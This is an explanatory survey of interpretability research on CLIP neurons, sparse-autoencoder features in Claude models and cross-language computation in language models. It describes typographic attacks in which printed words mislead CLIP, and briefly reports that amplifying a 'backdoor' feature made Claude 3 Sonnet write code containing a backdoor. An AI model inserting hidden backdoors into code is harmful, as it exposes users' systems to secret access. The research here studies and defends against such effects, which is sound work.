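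Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) used a more informative comparison in *Language-biased image classification*. People take longer to say what a picture shows when it has the wrong word printed on it, and longer still when the word's meaning is close to the picture's. Most psychological theories explain this by assuming that written words and pictures activate the same representations of meaning. If CLIP had such shared representations, its mistakes might also depend on how close the word and picture are in meaning.

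The researchers printed 150 words, one at a time, on each of 274 pictures. Twelve of the words were broad, such as "animal", and 138 were specific. When CLIP chose among broad categories, a broad word changed its answer for 92.77% of the pictures. With specific words and specific categories, the figure was 73.97%. CLIP sometimes changed its answer even when the printed word was not one of the options. Broad words changed 41.24% of its specific answers, and specific words changed 28.29% of its broad ones. Some of the new answers were related to the printed word, so CLIP was apparently responding to part of the word's meaning.

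Ambiguous captions explain some of these changes. When Lemesle and colleagues rewrote the captions to mention the printed word and refer to the picture behind it, the rate of change for specific words and specific categories fell from 73.97% to 34.92%.

But the changes did not depend on how close the printed word was in meaning to CLIP's original answer for the picture. The researchers measured this closeness with a separate word embedding and found about the same range of similarity whether or not the answer had changed. They also compared the encoder's outputs for different pictures before and after printing the same word on all of them. The word made the outputs for all the pictures more alike, but "animal" had no special effect on the pictures of animals. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that the image encoder represents written words separately from pictured objects. They got similar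 results with several versions of CLIP, including RN50-x4, the model with the Spider-Man neuron.

This is good evidence that CLIP doesn't process words and pictures together as people do, but weaker evidence against shared features. Suppose adding the printed word "dog" shifted the representation of every picture by the same amount in the direction that represents pictured dogs. The word might then override a picture of a cat about as often as a picture of a truck, and the relations among the pictures would change little, even though the word and pictured dogs shared a direction. The study also examined the encoder's final output, where a shared neuron would be one of many contributions.

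### Separating spelling from seeing

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested the link between names and objects without using CLIP's text encoder. They gave the image encoder photographs and images of written category names, then matched each photograph with the name for which the encoder's output was most similar. The match was correct for 15.58% of photographs of places and 10.58% of ImageNet photographs, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing. Matching the same photographs with captions through the text encoder was correct for 37.25% and 56.72%, respectively. The image encoder therefore connects written names with what they stand for, but weakly.

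CLIP can also read meaningless strings of letters. The researchers made pictures of 20,000 random letter strings, and CLIP matched 61.77% of them to the correct text, compared with 76.38% for 20,000 real words. It had almost certainly never seen most of the random strings, so it must have some ability to recognise spelling without knowing the word.

The team then looked for parts of the encoder's output, a list of 512 numbers, that carry only one of the two abilities. They trained one projection to preserve spelling and ignore objects, and another to do the opposite. Each projection keeps some directions in the output and discards the rest. The spelling projection worked best with 64 directions. In that smaller space, CLIP matched 91.89% of pictured real words with their text but classified only 0.19% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

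The projection for objects kept 256 directions. It reduced the matching of pictured words from 76.27% to 1.39%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.72% to 50.37%. Materzyńska and colleagues also took 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, and the projection raised accuracy on these from 49.4% to 77.2%.

Such a clean separation is hard to explain if CLIP represents a written name and its object in exactly the same way. But the two representations could still partly overlap. The reading test required CLIP to pick one word out of about 20,000, and a representation too coarse for that could still place the printed word "dog" closer to images of dogs than to images of trucks.

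### Attention heads that read

Later studies looked for the parts of the network that carry information about written words into the output. They mostly used versions of CLIP with a vision transformer, which gathers information from a picture's patches into an extra list of numbers called the class token. Attention heads control how much each patch adds to this list, and the final list becomes the encoder's output.

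In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) found that the last four attention layers make most of the direct contribution to the image encoder's output. For each head in these layers, they searched a pool of 3,498 text descriptions for those that best explained how the head's contribution varied between images. One head's top descriptions were all about letters, such as "A photo with the letter V". Another head's top descriptions were about both groups of people and written numbers, including "Image with four people" and "An image of the number 3".

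The counting head seems to represent a concept shared between pictures and text. However, a head contributes a vector, so groups of people and written numerals could use different directions within it. The descriptions also depend on which sentences were in the pool, and some heads had no clear role.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, tested whether particular attention heads cause CLIP's mistakes with written labels. In five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, they first trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object or the printed word from the class token at each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, then rose abruptly in the second half, reaching over 99% by the end.

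They then printed text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to that area. Working down the ranking, they switched off each head whose removal weakened the effect of written labels, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. This removed between 8 of 144 heads and 29 of 288, depending on the model. Accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet categories with misleading words added rose by 16.74 to 22.06 points. Accuracy on a separate reading test fell by 8 to 30 points.

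These heads carry much of the text's influence, but not all of it. Blurring the text before giving CLIP the picture worked better than switching off the heads. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) traced the connections among attention heads and the blocks of ordinary neurons between them. They found that deactivating the connections through which written labels affect CLIP can defend it against that effect.

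Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, used a transcoder to extract separate dictionary features from each head. They describe some features that respond to pictures that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, and others that respond to pictures that share only similar text, such as the names "Tamron" and "Tabor". Most of the features in any one head tended to be of the same kind. Suppressing the text heads raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 46.9 points and lowered it on ordinary pictures by at most about one point.

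One of their two measures could hide a shared concept, though. It scores a feature as more likely to be about text when the pictures that activate it differ from one another. A feature for both spiders and the word "spider" would respond to quite different pictures, so it could be mistaken for a text feature. The second measure, which is based on how much the printed area contributes to a feature, does not have this problem.

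Separate routes for text and objects are consistent with either answer, because any system that recognises spiders both by sight and by reading must process fur and letters differently before it can combine the results. A shared concept would require the later steps to treat those results alike, and the separable spelling directions in CLIP's output indicate that they do so only partly.

Switching off the spider neuron could test whether CLIP needs it to recognise both the animal and the word, but CLIP might still recognise both even if it normally uses the neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues found in their 2024 study of CLIP's neurons that many neurons carry the same information and that later parts of the network can compensate for missing ones. When they replaced the activity of every neuron in one layer with its average, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged only what the neurons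 contribute to the output through later attention heads, which prevents compensation, accuracy fell to 29.6%.

Dictionary features may be better targets for intervention. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes using them to defend against written labels, although only 10 to 15% of the features in deeper layers were steerable.

### Image models without captions

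A model could learn some links between words and objects from pictures alone, without captions. Materzyńska and colleagues point out that products, signs and labels often show a name beside the thing it refers to. A network that learned to predict one part of a picture from another might therefore connect the word "stop" with the shape of a stop sign.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) shows that training without captions can at least produce the abilities needed for reading. Large image models trained this way matched CLIP-style models on questions about pictures, including questions about charts and written text. Training on a larger share of pictures that contain text helped especially. But the comparison measured performance, not what single neurons respond to. Answering questions also requires a language component, which could connect the word to the object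 even if the image model kept them apart. A model therefore doesn't need captions to represent text in pictures, but it remains uncertain whether it needs them to develop neurons like CLIP's.

### Spiders or pictures about spiders?

Whether the Spider-Man neuron matches a human concept depends partly on what its label means. If the label means that a spider is present, the neuron has poor specificity, because the printed word "spider" can activate it when the image shows no spider. But the word is a correct example if the label means that the image is related to spiders. CLIP's training favours this broader meaning, since a photograph of a sign that reads "spider" is likely to have a caption containing the word.

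People can easily tell a thing from its written name. CLIP has some of the information it would need to do the same, because its output represents spelling partly separately from visual concepts, and it makes fewer mistakes when captions mention the printed word. But if a neuron responds to both the thing and its name, its activity alone doesn't show which one is in the picture.

The difference matters when someone needs a model to respond to the concept itself and not to its written name. Hufe and colleagues tested a medical model based on CLIP on pictures of skin lesions with misleading text added. The text lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the attention heads that respond to text raised it to 81.4%.

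Sharing neurons between unrelated concepts can also cause such errors. Gandelsman and colleagues used concepts that share neurons to design pictures that would mislead CLIP. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of every 100 dog pictures made this way as deer, compared with 0.3 when the researchers chose the neurons at random. The other four pairs of categories gave between 5.3 and 8 errors per 100. Removing the influence of written words would therefore make CLIP's neurons more specific, but they still would not match the concepts people name them after.

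## Do large language models have similar features?

Large language models have features that respond to one subject in several languages, and some also respond to photographs. Goh and colleagues studied CLIP by examining neurons one at a time, whereas the main study of a large language model used sparse autoencoders to extract dictionary features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had extracted understandable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was not yet known whether the method would also work on a model of commercial size.

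### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream also has fewer entries than a layer of neurons, so the autoencoders take less compute to train. Because the stream sums the outputs of all the earlier layers, a feature that Sonnet builds up over several layers should appear there whole.

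The autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Here x is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one token, and x̂ is the reconstruction. F is the number of features in the dictionary. Each d is the direction of one feature, a list as long as x, and f(x) is how active that feature is at this token. The list b is a fixed starting point, the same for every token, to which the active features add. The activity of feature i comes from a second set of learned weights eᵢ and a learned number aᵢ:

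fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The feature is therefore off unless the weighted sum of the entries in x is large enough to make the total positive. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on activity, weighted by λ, which the team set to 5. The penalty multiplies each activity by the length of the feature's direction. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

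The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, so as much as 35% could be unexplained. Some features were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. These made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

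Even that number is too small to cover every concept Sonnet can name. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A concept was more likely to have its own feature if its name was common in the training text, and the larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. They could not tell whether the frequency that matters is in Sonnet's training data or the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar.

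A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of two features, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state, which together would specify New York City. CLIP represents Mike Pence similarly, through a combination of neurons that each stand for something else.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure how specific the feature is, the team took roughly 1,000 pieces of text that activated it and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well the feature's label fitted each one.

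| Score | Fit between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the words that activated the feature |
| 2 | Loosely related to those words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies those words |

Text that strongly activated the feature fit the label very well. Weaker activations came from related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The team scored three more features the same way, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They had picked all four for their simple meanings, so the scores don't describe a typical feature.

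For a fairer sample, the researchers drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus explained each one, then used the explanation to predict its activity on text the model had not seen. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. This supports the labelling claim for dictionary features in general, but only in comparison with Sonnet's neurons.

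To test whether the bridge feature follows its subject across languages, the researchers took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the dictionary. CLIP's "positivity" neuron responded to thanks in several languages, but Goh and colleagues found no such case outside the Latin alphabet. The bridge feature responds to six languages with little or no spelling in common. However, the test used only one sentence per language about one very famous bridge, and the researchers do not count how many features pass such a test.

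Sonnet also has separate features for words. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature is the one for the bridge itself. The second most active responds to the word "bridge" in many languages, the third to words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate", and the fourth to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including German names. The fifth responds to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Researchers can therefore distinguish the name from the thing, at least roughly, which was hard to do with CLIP's Spider-Man neuron.

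Sonnet accepts pictures as well as text, and the bridge feature is active on pictures of the bridge. This is more surprising than it would be for a unit in CLIP, because the autoencoder learned the feature's direction from data that contained no pictures. Photographs of the bridge push Sonnet's residual stream in that same direction, so the connection between the pictures and the text must come from Sonnet rather than the autoencoder.

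Some features are active on almost any picture, so the team ignored those that also responded to a photograph of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The next two respond to descriptions of places in San Francisco and to San Francisco phone numbers. These resemble the "topic features" that Goh and colleagues described in CLIP, since a phone number and a photograph of a bridge have only the city in common.

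To test whether the feature affects Sonnet's output, the researchers held it at ten times its highest recorded activation while the model answered questions. Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a fair test of the label, because the researchers had chosen the label from text that already activated the feature, and now they switched the feature on where it would normally have been off. But ordinary text never produces activations that high, so the experiment gives little information about what the feature does at its usual strength.

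### Errors in code

A feature for a bridge could be little more than a list of its names in different languages. Templeton and colleagues therefore also looked for features that depend on what text means, including in computer code, where it is possible to say exactly what is correct.

They wrote a short Python function for adding two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in one place. A feature in the smallest dictionary was active almost continuously on the misspelled name. It was also active on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, whose notation looks very different from Python's, but not when "rihgt" appeared in English directions for a walk, so it doesn't detect misspellings in general. It also responded to other errors in code, including division by zero, a negative number given to a function that repeats a word, and a false assertion such as 1 == 2. The team concluded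 that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them, since they suspect that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of error.

Steering the feature in either direction changed Sonnet's output. When the researchers held it at three times its maximum on a correct program, Sonnet produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they set it to a large negative value on the faulty program, Sonnet gave the answer the program would have produced without the mistake. When they also added an extra prompt symbol to the end of the input, Sonnet rewrote the function with the variable spelled correctly. The researchers acknowledge that this last result depends on small details of the prompt, but all three show that the feature influences Sonnet's output and does not merely detect errors.

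Another feature responds to functions that perform addition. It is active on the name of a function called "bar" if the code defines "bar" as adding two numbers or as calling a second function that adds them, but not if the code defines it as multiplying them. The name "bar" doesn't indicate what the function does. When the team switched the feature on for a function that multiplies and asked for the result with 1 and 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

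These two features may be unusual. The team saw some transfer of more basic code features from Python to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. They suspected that more abstract features cover more languages, but the error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

Two features related to computer security respond to an even wider range of inputs. One responds to security flaws in code, discussions of such flaws, and pictures of people getting past security measures. The other responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and to pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery containing concealed USB drives. When the researchers increased the second feature's activation, Sonnet wrote a program that contained a backdoor. The label "backdoor" fits the discussions and the program, but most people wouldn't call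 a hidden camera a backdoor. The feature seems to represent something broader, perhaps secret access, which a person labelling it from the text alone would have missed.

### Weak activations and missed examples

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the text that activates the feature most strongly. Most of the text that activates it does so only weakly, and much of that text has little or nothing to do with the bridge. CLIP's East Africa neuron had a similar problem.

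The problem is most serious for tracing circuits, because a later feature might depend on a combination of the bridge feature and several others, all at low strength. Someone who knew only what the bridge feature means at high strength would misread that combination.

Templeton and colleagues agree that their features become less specific as they weaken, and they offer several explanations without deciding among them. The strength might reflect how likely it is that the bridge is the subject. Or the feature might respond fully to the bridge and partly to related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. In either case, the weak activations would be part of a graded concept, as many human concepts are. But the autoencoder might also have separated the features imperfectly, directions that are not quite at right angles might interfere with one another, or the label might be slightly wrong.

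Their main answer is that weak activations don't matter much. Setting every activation below a threshold to zero can make a feature more specific without greatly worsening the reconstruction, and the largest activations influence what the model does the most. On this view, it makes more sense to weight each activation by its strength than to count them all equally. The label then covers a much larger share of the feature's activity.

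Later work on neurons gives this answer some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But that model may not be typical. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token ranged from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so those models still needed many fairly weak activations.

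One of Templeton and colleagues' own experiments also shows that how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its importance relative to other features. They gave Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which should end with "Sacramento". They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the greatest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Yet the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the sentence and the California feature only the 97th, so a list of the most active features can leave out ones the model is using. These ranks don't refute the answer about weak activations, because a feature can be near its own maximum and still rank low among other features.

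The same experiment is some of the paper's best evidence that Sonnet uses these features, because the researchers switched off features that were active at their natural strength. When they changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, switching off the Bryant and Lakers features still had the greatest effect, but switching off the California and Los Angeles features now had little. Sonnet apparently used each feature where it was relevant to the answer. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other sentences the features they found mostly reflected the input or output and revealed no interesting intermediate steps. Anthropic later traced such steps in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that the model shares between languages.

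A feature may also fail to respond when its subject is present, but Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this. A test of sensitivity needs an unbiased sample of text about the subject, which is difficult to collect. Many features may also represent something narrower than their labels, so they would not respond to examples that fit the label but not the feature's real meaning. The researchers offer the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check and leave the rest to future work. Those sentences are easy cases because each names and describes the bridge. A harder test would be a passage that describes a red suspension bridge in the fog without naming it.

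The paper offers good evidence of specificity at high activation for a few hand-picked features, but very little evidence of sensitivity for any, to support the claim that features match their concepts. The abstract acknowledges that the researchers lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture what Sonnet computes.

### Faces made of text

One difficulty with the bridge feature is that the sentences about the bridge contain its name. Drawings made of text avoid this. Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar studied two kinds in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, so two @ signs might be eyes. SVG is a code format that describes a picture as a list of shapes, each with a size, colour and position. A language model receives both as ordinary text.

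The researchers had Claude draw smiling faces in both formats and deleted every comment or description that might give away what the drawing was. As in the earlier study, they found features using sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the @ sign and the SVG circle that each stood for an eye, and on written descriptions of eyes in several languages. The team found similar features for mouths, noses, ears, dogs and cats, in models ranging from 3.5 Haiku to the more capable Sonnet 4.5.

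Whether the eye feature activates on a shape depends on what comes before it. An @ sign on its own does not activate the feature, but a single underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two @ signs are enough. In SVG code, the feature activates on the small circles only after a larger circle has established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes of a complete yellow face to the start of the code, the feature no longer activated on them.

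The order matters because a language model processes text in order, so a feature's activity at one point can reflect only the text up to that point. In a human artist's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. Moving the nose code after the eye code activated one. People also rely partly on context to recognise faces, since two dots look like eyes only if they are in the right place on something like a head. But a person looking at a finished drawing recognises the nose whether the artist drew it first or last.

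The features also sometimes respond to the wrong parts of a drawing. In Sonnet 4.5, the eye feature responded to a dog's ears and nose as well as its eyes. When the researchers moved the curves that formed the dog's mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar and stayed active into the code for the bell. A rounded red rectangle could well be a mouth in another drawing, and the researchers compare the effect to people seeing animals in clouds. They also report that the eye feature in Haiku 3.5 is sensitive to the colour of the circles, but elsewhere in the note they call such features resilient to changes in colour and radius, so it is unclear how much each detail matters.

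To test whether features like these can also shape a drawing, the team gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for another in a similar style. They steered the model with features whose main direct effect is to make a particular word more likely to come next, such as "say smile". Setting this feature to a negative value turned the smile into a frown, and a value halfway to that one gave a straight mouth. A negative value also produced a frown in ASCII. A "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles.

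The note's "motor neurons" are dictionary features, and they worked better for steering than features that respond when a subject appears in the input. Recognising a smile and producing one may therefore involve partly different features. If so, no single feature would match everything people mean by "smile".

The drawings contain no words for what they show, so the eye feature can't just be detecting the word "eye" in several languages. It could still combine the outputs of separate detectors for prose, ASCII and SVG, as CLIP's spider neuron might do for pictures and words. The "say smile" experiment is some evidence against complete separation, because one feature altered drawings in two formats. However, the team did not investigate how the model gets from characters to the idea of an eye. Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab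 meeting. The note covers mainly concrete objects and doesn't report how many features behave this way.

### Are these single neurons again?

The evidence from Sonnet suggests that most dictionary features are not single neurons, but work from late 2026 has reopened the question. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features in their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of them no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that some transcoder features in open models are nearly copies of individual neurons, and that these account for over half of all feature activity in late layers. Such copies are much less common in early layers, and neurons still respond to a mixture of things when moderately active. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates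 that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But a neuron's single job can concern a word rather than a concept. For example, one neuron in the study adds the name "John" for both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The 82% figure may well be right for Sonnet even if neurons elsewhere are easier to understand than researchers had thought, because the later results come from other models and mostly from individual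 layers, while Sonnet's features came from the sum of many layers.

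## Do language models compute with the same features in different languages?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on sentences about the bridge in Korean and Greek as well as English, but that doesn't mean Sonnet uses the feature when it answers a question in Korean. A model could have features that respond in every language and still compute its answers separately in each one. To test this, researchers take a feature identified in one language, change it while the model is working in another, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's label.

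Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* in English, French and Chinese. The French version is *Le contraire de "petit" est "*. Each version stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be the answer. They used attribution graphs to trace how the model got from the prompt to its answer.

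### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, then replace the model's blocks of neurons with the transcoder's features to get what they call a replacement model. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

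In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of the prompts. The tests were fairly hard because they used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism.

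With attention fixed, the direct influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a product, as it was for Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the earlier feature s is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. The total input to t is the sum of all the influences on it, and t becomes active if this sum passes a threshold. As an invented example, suppose a feature for the word "opposite" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature for antonyms, while a feature for "small" has an activation of 2 and a connection of −0.1. They contribute 1.2 and −0.2, so the antonym feature receives 1.0 in total.

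Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Pruning removes the features and connections that have little influence on the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. The pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand. The published diagrams show these groups, so how neat the diagrams look depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

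### One question in three languages

The graphs for the three prompts were very similar. Lindsey and colleagues describe the computation as having three parts: an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (the idea of smallness) and an output language. The first two rely mostly on features that respond in many languages. In the French prompt, for example, the model receives the word "contraire" in several pieces. Its early layers combine the pieces and activate multilingual features for opposites. These features and others for small size then activate features that promote words for "large". Features that identify the text's language help select the word in that language.

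The researchers counted 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other ten had too little influence on the answer in at least one language to survive the pruning. The figure of 10 is closer to a measure of what the model used, because activity alone only shows what a feature responds to. It may be a little low, since a feature that falls just below the pruning threshold in one language counts as missing.

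The graphs also leave out an important step. The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to, but the method takes attention as given. The graph therefore shows that the model detected a request for an opposite and then promoted words for "large", but not how the first led to the second. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a weakness of their approach.

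### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They settled on the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

The researchers first changed the operation from finding an antonym to finding a synonym. A group of antonym features becomes active in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt, just before Haiku gives an opposite. Using an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small", the researchers found a similar group of synonym features at the same depth. They then suppressed the antonym features and activated the synonym features while Haiku processed each of the three original prompts. Haiku answered each one with a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language (English, French or Chinese). The features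 that promote "large" also became weaker, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same.

In the second swap, the researchers replaced the operand. Some early features active on the word "small" represent size, and similar features active on "hot" represent temperature. They replaced the size features on "small", "petit" and "小" with the temperature features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

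A group of features in the first few layers identifies the language, partly from the opening quotation mark. In the last swap, the researchers replaced this group with the one for another language, and Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two swaps are the best evidence for shared computation, because the new features came from English prompts and worked in French and Chinese. If Haiku computed opposites separately in each language, synonym features from an English prompt would probably have had no sensible effect on a Chinese prompt. But the experiments don't rule out other features that serve the same function in only one language.

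The strength of the intervention is a reason for caution, as it was with the bridge feature in Sonnet. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the answer did not change below about four times. However, it changed at about the same strength in all three languages, as one would expect if the features have the same role in each.

It is also unclear how often Haiku computes answers with shared features, as it did in the case study. Lindsey and colleagues report that a few other simple prompts also relied on the same important features in every language. But attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes.

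### Measuring the overlap

For a more general estimate, Lindsey and colleagues measured how often the same features are active on a text and its translation. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they then calculated

intersection over union = features active in both versions / features active in either version

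If 40 features are active on the English paragraph, 50 on the French one, and 30 on both, then 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 are active on at least one, so the overlap is 30/60 = 0.5. The overlap ranges from 0, when no active features are shared, to 1, when all are.

Some features would be active on almost any two paragraphs, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same pairs of languages. Only the overlap above this baseline can reflect shared meaning.

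Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and many more in the middle ones. This fits the circuit for "small", where the model first has to turn pieces of words into meanings and finally choose a word in one language. Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. Similar spelling might explain some of the overlap between English and French, which share an alphabet and many similar words, but it doesn't explain their overlap with Chinese.

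The measure is limited because it counts barely active and strongly active features equally, whether or not the model uses them. In a follow-up note, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee of Anthropic reported that the overlap also rises with text length. One explanation is that longer texts have more accidental activations. Another is that more context improves the model's interpretation of a passage, so more of its features reflect the meaning.

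Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so accidental activations should affect them equally. The last sentences overlapped more. When they compared unrelated paragraphs instead, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results support the second explanation, though unrelated paragraphs may overlap more at the start simply because paragraph openings resemble one another whatever their subject. The results also mean that overlap scores from texts of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

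### Moving a concept without its language

Activation patching doesn't require a transcoder or a dictionary. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it will answer in. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer open model from Meta.

Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate. In one example, the task in the first prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the task in the second is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. They repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

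| Layers at which they copied the activations | Most likely answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the earliest layers, the copied activations did not change the answer. From layer 12 they carried the output language, and from about layer 17 they also carried the concept. Between those layers, the model produced the Italian for "lemon", which was not the correct answer to either prompt. This was possible only because the activations carried the instruction to answer in Italian at an earlier layer than the concept.

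Two explanations fit this pattern. The model might represent the concept and the language independently. Or it might represent "book" differently in every language and translate from each language to each other one by a separate route. Dumas and colleagues devised an experiment to tell these apart. If the concept and the language are independent, the representation of the German word for "book" is roughly a sum:

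z(book in German) = z(book) + z(German)

The average over several languages is then

z(book) + the average of the language parts

so the concept survives. If the model mixes concept and language together, the average should be a muddle that is harder to translate than any of the originals.

The researchers took the activations for the same concept from prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and five output languages. They averaged these activations and inserted the result at the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word for "book" was higher with the average than with the activations from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair did not raise it, so the improvement seems to come from combining languages and not just from smoothing out noise.

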